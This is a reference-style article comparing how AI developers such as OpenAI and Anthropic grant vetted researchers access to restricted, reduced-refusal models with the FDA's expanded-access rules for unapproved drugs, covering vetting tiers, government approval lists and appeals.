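# Access to restricted AI models for vetted researchers, compared with the FDA's expanded-access conditions

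## Restricted AI models and the FDA's expanded-access rule

A restricted model is an AI model, or a version of one with fewer refusals, that its developer supplies only to approved users, usually because it has a dangerous capability. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if misused, such as finding exploitable software flaws or guiding work on pathogens. Security engineers and biologists have good reasons to want the same abilities, so some developers make exceptions for applicants they have vetted by checking their identity, institution, purpose and security.

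American drug law contains a similar, older exception. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. Under expanded access, however, a seriously ill patient may receive an unapproved drug as treatment, outside a clinical trial, if the request meets set conditions. The FDA first wrote such conditions down in 1987 and has revised them since. Whether they could also govern access to restricted AI models depends on how closely the two situations match. One clear difference is that a patient bears most of the risk of a drug, while strangers bear most of the risk of a misused model.

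### How a developer restricts a model

A restricted AI model may differ little from a public one. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the US company Anthropic, describes two products launched in June 2026 that run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a weaker model. Mythos 5, which went first to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, has the safeguards lifted in some areas. Its users get reduced refusals, meaning that the model answers sensitive requests it declines for ordinary users. Restriction can also be brief. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months before the public version appeared, Anthropic had judged no existing safeguards sufficient for a model of this class and had let only a handful of organisations use it.

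A developer cannot simply remove a model's dangerous capabilities, because defenders need many of the same ones as attackers. In software security, a defender must find a flaw before repairing it, and often has to build a working attack to prove that the flaw matters. An attacker also finds the flaw and builds the attack. A model that does this work well can help either of them, and the wording of a request seldom reveals which one sent it. Biology has a similar difficulty, since knowledge of how a virus infects cells is used to design vaccines but could also help someone make a more dangerous virus. Refusing whole topics blocks defenders along with attackers. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though it said they trigger in under 5% of sessions on average.

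To treat defenders and attackers differently, a developer has to know who is asking and keep control of the model. It can keep control by hosting the model on its own servers, where users exchange text with it over a network. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, never leave those servers. The developer can then decide for each account which model to provide, which requests to refuse and how to monitor use, and it can close the account later. An access tier is a level of access defined by such settings. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three tiers: broad, even anonymous, use of deliberately limited models; registered use of substantial ones; and use of models at or near the frontier by vetted organisations for vetted purposes.

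Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, describe such decisions in more detail. A developer chooses a group of users, the aspects of the model they can reach (such as its outputs or weights) and a style of access, such as sampling outputs or fine-tuning, which means training the model further. They also warn that a downloadable model can spread worldwide and cannot be retracted. An exception for vetted users has little effect once anyone can copy the weights, so a rule borrowed from expanded access could only work for models that stay hosted and can't be downloaded. Even then, closing an account does not recover an attack program that the user has already saved.

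### Investigational drugs and their trials

An investigational drug is a drug still under study that the FDA has not approved for sale. Before the drug is given to people, a sponsor must normally file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the agency. The sponsor is the company, institution or doctor responsible for the IND. These rules are in Part 312 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the government keeps updated online as the eCFR.

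eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* describes the three phases that testing in people generally follows. Phase 1 examines how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises, typically in 20 to 80 people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular condition, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 usually enrols several hundred to several thousand people and gathers the evidence for an overall judgement of benefit and risk. Most pivotal trials, whose results are meant to decide whether the FDA approves the drug, are in Phase 3.

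Expanded access is for patients who cannot wait for a drug's trials to finish and cannot join them. They may have a different stage of the disease from the one under study, live too far from a trial site, or apply after enrolment has closed.

### From informal practice to a written rule

The FDA let patients have investigational drugs as treatment long before its regulations mentioned the practice. The FDA's proposed rule, *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2006), lists the names that doctors and officials used: "compassionate use INDs", "single-patient protocol exceptions", "large open protocols". Most of these arrangements served one patient, but a few were very large. More than 10,000 people obtained the first cardioselective beta-blockers and the first calcium channel blockers for one kind of angina this way.

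In 1987 the FDA wrote one form of the practice into its rules. A sponsor could supply a drug to a broad group of patients who had a serious or immediately life-threatening disease and no comparable or satisfactory alternative. Controlled trials had to be under way or complete, and the sponsor had to be pursuing approval with due diligence. The agency estimated in 2006 that more than 100,000 patients had received drugs under such programmes. For individual patients, the 1987 rule provided only an emergency procedure and set no criteria for granting a request.

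Critics of that gap argued that knowledge of the unwritten policies was concentrated among physicians at academic medical centres, who knew the drugs and the FDA's procedures, so patients treated elsewhere had less chance of access. Others observed that access had gone mainly to people with cancer or HIV-related conditions. Congress responded by putting expanded access into statute in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. According to the act's conference report, Congress wanted this opportunity to be open to anyone whose illness was life-threatening or seriously debilitating and had no effective approved treatment.

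The present regulation followed in 2009. The FDA received 119 comments on its draft, according to *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use* (2009). Some advocacy groups wanted nearly unrestricted access for patients without alternatives once a drug had passed Phase 1, while others wanted none until late in development, ideally after Phase 3. Drug companies feared delays to their trials and new administrative costs. The FDA said it had to reconcile patients' wish to decide about their own care with society's interest in developing new therapies efficiently and the need to protect vulnerable patients from unacceptable risks. When one commenter objected that few healthcare providers or consumers read FDA regulations, the agency agreed that new regulations alone would not raise awareness enough to meet its goals for broader and more equitable access, and it promised publicity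 and education as well.

The old complaint also applies to AI. An access programme that relies on personal contacts, or on criteria nobody outside the company can see, will tend to favour large and well-connected institutions, whatever its designers intend.

### The general conditions

The 2009 regulation covers expanded access for individual patients, intermediate-size groups and widespread use. Section 312.305(a) applies to all three, and section 312.310(a) adds two conditions for individual patients. The last column of the table is an interpretation based on the interests the FDA named in 2009.

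| Condition | Who decides | Whose interest it protects |
|---|---|---|
| The patient has a serious or immediately life-threatening disease or condition: 312.305(a)(1) | FDA | The patient, whom an unproven drug might harm for little reason |
| No comparable or satisfactory alternative therapy exists: 312.305(a)(1) | FDA under the regulation; the doctor under the statute | The patient, who might otherwise pass over a proven treatment |
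| The potential benefit justifies the potential risks, and those risks are not unreasonable in the context of the disease: 312.305(a)(2) | FDA | The patient |
| Supplying the drug will not interfere with trials that could support its approval, or otherwise compromise its development for that use: 312.305(a)(3) | FDA | Future patients |
| The probable risk from the drug is not greater than the probable risk from the disease: 312.310(a)(1) | The doctor | The patient |
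| The patient cannot obtain the drug under another IND or protocol, for instance in a trial: 312.310(a)(2) | FDA | Future patients, who need the trials to fill |

For the opening condition, the regulation defines a disease as "immediately life-threatening" if death is reasonably likely within months, or if premature death is likely without early treatment. A disease is "serious" if it substantially affects day-to-day functioning. Short-lived illness that clears up by itself will usually not qualify, but the regulation leaves the assessment to clinical judgement.

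The rule has both the doctor and the FDA assess risk because they know different things. The doctor knows the patient, while the FDA may hold confidential results on the drug that it generally cannot share. The FDA acknowledges in *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use Questions and Answers* (2026) that it may therefore reach a different conclusion from the doctor's without being able to explain why.

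The statute, in U.S. Code's *Food and Drugs*, has the licensed physician determine that an individual patient has no comparable or satisfactory alternative, while the regulation requires the FDA to determine this. In practice both consider it, since FDA's *Expanded Access* also tells physicians to establish it before they apply. The difference matters for AI because an applicant's own expert and an outside authority could easily disagree about whether a public model would be sufficient.

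Neither section lists the willingness of patient and doctor as a condition, and neither does the five-point list on the FDA's general page, *Expanded Access*, though popular summaries sometimes begin with it. Other rules generally make it necessary. The treating doctor must ensure that the patient has given informed consent, even in an emergency, unless one of the narrow exceptions in the consent rules applies. Under the statute a person asks for a drug "acting through a physician", and under the regulation only a licensed physician may give the treatment, so a patient who can't find a doctor willing to take the case cannot make a request.

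Under the FDA's rule, a patient's consent carries moral weight because the patient bears the risk. A scientist's willingness to use a restricted AI model is no evidence that the people its misuse could injure would accept the danger, and none of the rule's six conditions protects people in their position.

### Using a model and studying it

Expanded access is treatment under the FDA's test because its primary purpose is to diagnose, monitor or treat a patient, whereas the usual study under an IND aims to find out whether the drug is safe or effective. The legal terms blur this distinction somewhat, since the regulation calls the treating doctor an "investigator". The FDA also counts expanded access as a clinical investigation for the purposes of consent, because it too requires a filing under an IND. But the agency says that "investigator" does not mean the doctor or the patient is taking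 part in a trial.

The phrase "vetted researcher" obscures a similar distinction in AI, between using a model and studying it. A security engineer might run a restricted model over a hospital's software to find flaws before criminals do, and a biologist might want its help with a vaccine. Both use the model to deal with a problem, roughly as a patient uses a drug to treat a disease. An evaluator who measures whether the same model could guide a novice through dangerous laboratory work is studying the model itself, and so resembles the investigator in a clinical trial. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) is about this second kind of access.

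The conditions work properly only for the engineer and the biologist, for whom it makes sense to ask whether a public model would serve as well. That question is almost meaningless for the evaluator, since nobody can measure a restricted model by testing a different one. The condition on interference creates a more serious problem. It protects the trials that decide approval from losing patients who would rather get the drug outside them. An evaluator's work may be part of what decides whether a model gets a wider release, so a rule that treated that work as competing with the evaluations would obstruct the evaluations it was supposed to protect.

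Many requests will mix the two purposes. A team might use a model to find flaws and then publish a paper on how well it performed. The primary-purpose test works fairly well for such requests. Under expanded access, the doctor or sponsor must send the FDA a written summary of the results, including adverse effects, after treating an individual patient, but learning from the treatment does not make it a trial.

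An applicant for a restricted model, however, is a scientist or an engineer, not a patient, and drug law has separate rules for scientists who use an unapproved drug as a tool. Studies in people that use a drug to explore a disease process count as Phase 1 research. According to the eCFR, drugs meant only for test tubes or laboratory animals are exempt from the rest of Part 312 if the supplier labels them as not for human use, uses due diligence to ensure that the recipient regularly does such tests and will use the shipment for them, and keeps records of what went to whom. The FDA can end the arrangement if the work proves unsafe or is not bona fide science.

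On vetting, this laboratory rule is arguably closer than expanded access to what AI developers do. However, it does not require a test of need or a weighing of benefit against risk, presumably because a drug that stays in a laboratory endangers few people. A restricted model's outputs can leave the laboratory in seconds, which is a reason to try the more demanding expanded-access conditions, even though they were written for patients.

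### Who would play each part

Proposals for FDA-style regulation of AI are familiar. In 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, urged Congress to create an FDA-like regime for the large-scale deployment of AI. Such proposals address ordinary approval but not expanded access, which is an exception to it. No published work appears to apply the expanded-access conditions to AI models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* is the closest, since it reserves its top tier for vetted organisations, but it ties access to a model's capability and demonstrated safety, whereas expanded access starts with a patient's need. The matching of roles below and the analysis based on it are therefore this reference's own.

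| Role in expanded access | Nearest counterpart for a restricted model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Patient: has the disease, consents, bears most of the risk | The scientist or engineer with a problem to solve | Doubtful: has the need but bears little of the risk |
| Doctor: judges the patient's risk, makes or supports the request, supervises treatment | The applicant's institution, or a senior scientist who answers for the work | Doubtful: often the same party as the applicant |
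| Sponsor: responsible for the IND, and usually the drug's manufacturer | The developer | Fairly close as supplier; doubtful as a party under outside supervision |
| FDA: determines whether the request meets the conditions | The developer again, or a government body | Doubtful: the supplier may be judging its own case |
| Ethics board: reviews the treatment plan and the patient's consent | A university committee, or a review panel at the developer | Doubtful: the board's duty is to the patient |
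| Trial investigator, outside expanded access | An evaluator who studies the model | Fairly close |

The difference in the doctor's row may matter more than it seems to. A patient who wants the drug must go through a licensed physician, who has a professional duty to someone other than the manufacturer. A security engineer who applies for a restricted model usually has an employer who wants the work done. An institution can still vouch for its staff and discipline them, which has some value, but its interests mostly align with the applicant's.

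Both an AI developer and a drug sponsor may refuse a request for access, and the FDA cannot compel a company to supply an investigational drug. They differ in what they stand to gain from agreeing. A sponsor may not market an investigational drug, needs the FDA's written permission to charge for it, and for an individual patient can recover only the direct costs of supplying it. Restricted models, by contrast, are commercial products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the same price for the public and restricted versions, $8 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and $40 per million output tokens. Organisations apply to Anthropic for the restricted version, so the company that earns the fees also runs the programme that checks applicants. Anthropic first deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government,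 but that is a much smaller role for government than the FDA's, which decides on each request using evidence that the doctor and the company may lack.

The ethics board, which American rules call an institutional review board, protects the rights and welfare of human research subjects. Someone whose hospital loses its records to a cyberattack is not a subject of the applicant's research, so a board that kept to its ordinary duty would have no reason to consider that person. University biosafety committees are a closer fit because they already consider what might escape from a laboratory, but few of them would know how to judge a request to search software for flaws.

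## How companies and governments choose who gets restricted models

Developers mostly choose who gets access to their restricted models. OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic each admit security specialists through one set of programmes and biologists through another. Google has a smaller role in these schemes. It was a launch partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and approved customers can use Anthropic's models through its cloud service. Starting in June 2026, the US government also decided for some weeks which customers could have access to certain models.

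### OpenAI's cyber programme

OpenAI opened its programme as a pilot on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request. The company therefore proposed to judge the person making the request, through what it called an identity and trust-based framework. Security researchers who wanted still more capable or permissive models could express interest in a higher, invitation-only level. OpenAI said it was moving quickly because it expected many models with strong cyber abilities, including downloadable ones, to become widely available soon, and it wanted defenders to have its best models first.

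The pilot has since become Daybreak, which has two tiers above ordinary use. On its help page, OpenAI recommends that most security teams start with Daybreak Blue. Blue reduces refusals by general-purpose models for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software or checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red is for more aggressive work that a system's owner has authorised, including penetration testing (attacking the system to find its weaknesses) and writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). Red reduces refusals on more models and also gives access to models specialised for security.

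The Blue and Red tiers differ most on the newest models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. On Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which include OpenAI's flagship model, vetted Blue users get the same refusals as the general public, although OpenAI is working on extending the reduction to Astra. Red covers all of these models and GPT-5.6 Cyber.

GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, requires separate approval on top of Red access. OpenAI first released it to a limited number of Red customers, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*. OpenAI added identity and account-security requirements for these customers, and the model checks in with the company more often when a user requests something high-risk.

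An individual who applies for Blue must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. The account also needs a security key, a small physical device used to sign in, that meets the FIDO2 standard. A passkey stored in software does not qualify. The required settings switch off passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text, so a stolen password is of little use. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to comply. Organisations go through their own onboarding, and only they can get Red through the normal process.

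OpenAI lists four factors in its decisions: identity and trust verification, risk, intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. It may also ask for details of an organisation's security capabilities and planned work. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. The fourth factor would be unusual in drug law, where the benefit that counts is the patient's own. OpenAI considers benefits to other people, which seems right for a technology whose risks also fall on other people. But a well-known security company can show that it strengthens the ecosystem more easily than a little-known maintainer of one piece of software can.

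After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI forbids approved users to resell access, build it into a product or pass it to customers. A separate partner programme, which includes Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike, covers firms that do security work for others. Under the arrangement in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the partner uses the model on behalf of the customer, who never gets direct access. The partner also agrees the limits of the work with the customer and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them.

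This partner is a better counterpart to the doctor in expanded access than an applicant's employer, because it has expertise and is separate from the organisation with the problem. But it also sells the service, so it has a financial reason to say yes.

Access can also come with data-sharing obligations. In late October 2026, OpenAI began telling Blue users that it would use data from sessions on personal accounts to improve its models, including their safeguards, even if they had chosen not to share it. Some users feared they would be training a competitor. Johnson reports that OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then said users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. Keeping sensitive work private conflicts with monitoring it for misuse, because the developer has to see some of the work to monitor it.

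### OpenAI's biology programmes

OpenAI describes its biology programmes in less detail. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and they request an application form from their account representative. OpenAI considers each institution's biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics, meaning those with both beneficial and harmful applications, but the models still block help with weapons. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims. A small laboratory without a service agreement cannot use this program, however strong its case, much as patients once had trouble getting unapproved drugs if their doctors did not know the FDA's unwritten policies.

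GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, has a separate access programme. OpenAI announced the model in April 2026 and restricted it because of biosecurity concerns, according to R&D World (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two ways the company has since widened access. It sponsors access for developers who build defences against biological threats, such as tools for detecting outbreaks early, and it admits selected US government and allied partners with approved public-health or biodefence missions. Academic groups, nonprofits, government-affiliated teams and "mission-driven" companies anywhere in the world may apply for sponsorship.

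Among the first users, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how AI can help design and evaluate medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to speed up its screening of mutant enzymes, partly to characterise emerging threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations wants to develop vaccines faster.

OpenAI is looking for projects with clear public benefit in which AI can materially improve the speed, quality or scale of defensive research. A team might still qualify if it could do the same work more slowly with a public model. Under the FDA's expanded-access conditions, by contrast, a patient with a satisfactory approved treatment could not get an investigational drug merely because it might work faster.

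### Glasswing, Mythos and Anthropic's verification programmes

Anthropic has made exceptions for particular users since at least May 2025, letting some use its models without classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous outputs. Anthropic said at the time that its staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policies and how well it protected information.

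Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was far larger. Anthropic had concluded that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and it did not plan to release the model generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In June it announced about 150 more members, which would have to meet security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

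Early on, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with the model's help, R&D World reports, and the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Repairs like these protect everyone who uses the software, so they are good evidence that restricted access can benefit people who don't have it. They are weaker evidence that the partners were well chosen, because smaller organisations might have used the model equally well. Anthropic did invite open-source maintainers to apply through another programme. It also suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run this kind of large-scale security work.

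Other security professionals could apply to the Cyber Verification Program. Its early form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, was for people already "experiencing cyber blocks" on work they believed to be legitimate. According to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), the safeguards blocked one researcher in the morning and Anthropic approved them that afternoon. Judging from the early approvals, the newsletter thought approval depended on public work tied to a specific organisation, such as published research, conference talks or credit for discovering flaws.

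On 6 October 2026 Anthropic replaced the programme's single level of access with three tiers and said that Glasswing members would move to the highest. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Work covered | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
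| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk testing of critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models but differ in how much their safeguards block. An individual who looks for software flaws can therefore now apply to use a class of model that only about 50 organisations could use in April. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data.

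Anthropic requires more evidence for higher tiers. For Defense Access, applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and confirm that their accounts have basic protections. Individuals may need to show a government-issued document and take a photo of themselves. Organisations that want Red Team Access must also confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use.

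A testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs one proof of standing in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can still qualify if it has a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certifications, and a redacted report, work agreement or client reference from the past 12 months. This alternative partly answers the complaint that vetting favours well-known institutions, because a competent small firm could assemble the documents without knowing anyone at Anthropic.

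Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to serve clients must apply again for each service. Under a managed service, the client doesn't prompt the model but receives finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company also keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor their use, though some customers are exempt.

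Approval for security work doesn't change the biology safeguards, so biologists apply separately through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic has also offered narrower exemptions. In July 2026, it told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible.

More precise ordinary safeguards also reduce the number of people who need an exception, because the public model can answer more of their harmless questions. Fable 5 passed many harmless biology questions to a weaker model until an update in August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut such switches by about 85% in testing.

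### The government's approved lists

The US government began with a voluntary process, set out in President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026. The order asks developers to give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", according to R&D World. A classified benchmark of cyber capability determines which models are covered, and the order leaves the administration to define the exact category.

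On 12 June, the US administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw access, citing national security, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that the directive barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had unveiled both models only days before. It took them offline for all users, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

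On 26 June, the Commerce Department sent a letter allowing Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). More than 100 companies and institutions would have access (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*, 2026). Fable 5, the public version, remained restricted (Constantin, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*, 2026).

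A model's danger depends on who uses it as well as on what it refuses to do. The more permissive version may have been released first because officials trusted a short list of known organisations more than filters that the whole public could try to defeat. Critics doubted that the original action, which had taken Fable offline, had any basis. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry believed the facts supported it.

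On the same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved. There were about 20 at first, and OpenAI did not name them. The company said that government approval of customers should not become the lasting norm, AsiaOne reports. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing company by company, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

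Her complaint points to the main difference from expanded access. The FDA can turn down a request, but it publishes its conditions, so an applicant can read them beforehand and use them to argue a case. A company missing from the administration's list seems to have had no comparable conditions to cite.

The ban on the two Anthropic models ended after some weeks, although Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. The government's influence over access lasted longer. In mid-July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) links this to a government programme called Gold Eagle and says the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak now needed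 official approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

By early September, companies were competing for a place in the "trusted partner" programme, which gave members access to advanced models before public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after in corporate America, but reported that people outside the administration were confused about the list.

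The June limits have since loosened. GPT-5.6 Sol is now available for ordinary use, and vetted users can apply to Anthropic for newer Mythos models. OpenAI says it makes Daybreak decisions itself. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government, but doesn't mention government involvement in its lower tiers. Neither company explains whether the administration's list still affects who gets access, so applicants can't be sure that the published criteria are the only ones.

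### When approved researchers lost access

In August 2026 some approved researchers lost access to Daybreak Blue, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. One had passed verification on 11 August and lost access on 19 August, while another had used the programme for more than a month. Several said that they had received no email about a change and that the application page had reset as though they had never applied.

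OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users", who would need to verify themselves again. It said it had emailed them instructions and was making sure the problem did not recur. Some users reported that the new check rejected them or would not start, and two said that three failed attempts had locked them out. One user said support staff had confirmed the technical fault but could not restore the earlier approval, reset the verification or change the new result. Another said staff could not tell them their status or why it had changed.

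These complaints come from people who chose to post, so they can't be used to estimate how many users lost access or how many eventually recovered it. But the posts are consistent with one another, and OpenAI confirmed the fault that caused the original loss. Nothing suggests that the company had decided these researchers were dangerous.

The episode exposed weaknesses in how OpenAI notified users and handled appeals. Users found that they had lost access before they received an explanation, which could leave a researcher without access halfway through repairing a flaw. To regain access, users had to repeat an automated check, and when that check failed, the staff they could reach had no power to overrule it. A working appeal would have needed someone who could review the earlier approval, see that OpenAI was at fault and restore access. Individual users also have no equivalent of the treating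 doctor, who could take up a patient's case with the manufacturer or the FDA.

Anthropic says it may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time, in its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but the company describes no separate appeal. Reapplying helps someone who forgot a document but is less useful to someone who believes the reviewer misjudged the evidence, because the same company will decide again.

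### Whether applicants must show need

The AI programmes start mainly with an applicant's identity and trustworthiness rather than need. All of them consider the intended use, but an applicant can have a legitimate use for a restricted model without needing it. For example, a penetration tester with excellent references might be able to do the same job as well with a public model.

Some programmes come close to testing whether applicants need access. Anthropic's early form was for people whom its safeguards had already blocked, and its current guidance is that security teams don't need special access for everyday work such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws. Being blocked shows that one model, at its ordinary setting, would not do the task, but not whether another company's model or a conventional security tool could. For the lower tiers, Anthropic does not require applicants to document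 that they were blocked.

Only Specialized Access explicitly requires applicants to show why a lower tier is not enough. They must "detail the activities you can't accomplish in the Red Team Access tier", which is the closest any of the programmes comes to the FDA's condition that no comparable or satisfactory alternative exists. They must also show that they have authority to test systemically important infrastructure. An organisation that qualifies for a lower tier receives it while Anthropic considers the rest of its application, so it can gather examples of what the lower tier does not allow.

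Even this requirement is narrow, because it compares only two settings of one company's products and leaves out rival models, specialist software and skilled people. Anthropic does not say whether its reviewers repeat the failed tasks or rely on the applicant's description. Existing Glasswing members were to move into the tier automatically, so some users may never have had to meet the requirement. No programme in the table requires proof that no alternative of any kind would be adequate.

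The table compares the developers' published criteria with the FDA's conditions, combining the two conditions on risk. "Partly" means the developer considers something related but does not set the condition itself. The interference column covers any question about whether access would disrupt outside evaluators' work or other tests that inform a wider release.

| Programme | Serious need | No satisfactory alternative | Benefit justifies risk | No interference with evaluations | No other route to the model |
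|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue and Red | No: intended use only | No | Partly: risk, use and contribution to security | No | No |
| OpenAI's life-science special access | No: intended use only | No | Partly: use, biosafety and security controls | No | No |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Partly: work on biological threats | No: AI must improve the work | Partly: clear public benefit | No | No |
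| Defense Access and Red Team Access | No: description of security work | No: guidance only | Partly: legitimacy and security, plus competence for Red Team | No | No |
| Specialized Access | Partly: testing of systemically important infrastructure | Partly: compared with the tier below | Partly: in-depth review with the US government | No | No |

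## Who must agree to a request

An AI developer can usually approve an applicant's access to a restricted model alone. Under expanded access, the patient, a licensed physician, the drug company, the FDA and an ethics board must all agree. The table lists what each agrees to, based on the roles the FDA lists for industry and on its guidance.

| Party | What agreement means | What happens after a refusal |
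|---|---|---|
| Patient | Accepts a drug that may not work and may cause serious side effects | The request ends |
| Physician | Judges that the drug is probably no riskier for this patient than the disease, and takes responsibility for care and reporting | The patient must find another physician |
| Company | Will supply the drug | The patient cannot get it, and the FDA cannot overrule the company |
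| FDA | Finds that the request meets the conditions in the regulation | Treatment may not begin |
| Ethics board | Finds the risks to the patient reasonable, the physician qualified and the consent form adequate | Treatment may not begin, except in an emergency |

The ethics board's review can be quick. According to FDA's *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Review of Individual Patient Expanded Access Submissions* (2023), the chair or one designated member may decide in place of the full board if the physician asks. The reviewer looks at the patient's history, the planned dose, the monitoring plan and the criteria for stopping. In an emergency, treatment can start before the review, but the board must be told within five working days.

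The FDA refuses a request by placing it on "clinical hold". If the agency takes no action within 30 days of receiving a new, non-emergency application, the application takes effect, though the ethics board must still approve. The FDA may allow a drug for one patient and later refuse it for another because the new patient has a second illness that makes the drug more dangerous, because new safety findings have appeared, or because the new patient could join a trial.

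### The company's veto

A company can obstruct a request without withholding the drug. A physician applying to the FDA normally relies on a company letter that lets the agency consult the manufacturing and safety data already on file. Without that letter, the physician must supply all the supporting information, which few would have.

Companies can have good reasons to refuse a request. The Reagan-Udall Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the FDA's work, suggests that a company consider how access would affect its trials, whether it knows enough about the drug's benefits and risks, and whether it has enough staff and enough of the drug to treat patients fairly.

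Since 2016, federal law has required companies developing drugs for serious diseases to publish their policies on expanded-access requests. A policy must explain how to apply, the general criteria, and how soon the company expects to acknowledge a request. Publishing a policy does not oblige the company to grant requests. OpenAI and Anthropic publish similar details about their cyber programmes, apparently by choice.

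The FDA allowed 17,806 of 17,964 requests for individual patients (99%) in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, according to FactCheck.org's *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026). That figure overstates a patient's chances because the drug company has normally agreed before a request reaches the agency, so requests that companies turned down are not counted. Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, told FactCheck.org that companies are "more likely to say no than the FDA, by far".

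The FDA's review may be useful even when it ends in approval, which the number of refusals doesn't capture. Alison Bateman-House, who co-chairs a New York University working group on access to unapproved drugs, says the agency uses confidential results from trials and other patients to require changes to a treatment plan before approving it.

### The patients who sued the FDA

Some terminally ill patients went to court to remove the FDA's veto. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against them in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007).

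The Abigail Alliance, a group of patients and their supporters, wanted companies to be allowed to sell some drugs to terminally ill people after Phase 1 trials. The FDA rejected an early version of the proposal in 2003, saying that most experimental cancer drugs have "potentially lethal toxicity" and that patients need a reasonable assessment of such risks before a drug becomes widely available.

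The Alliance then relied on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to deprive anyone of life or liberty without due process of law. The Alliance argued that this liberty included the right of a terminally ill patient with no approved options to decide, with a doctor, whether to seek a drug that had passed Phase 1. A trial court rejected the argument in 2004, but a divided appeals panel accepted it in 2006. The full appeals court reheard the case and rejected the claim by eight votes to two.

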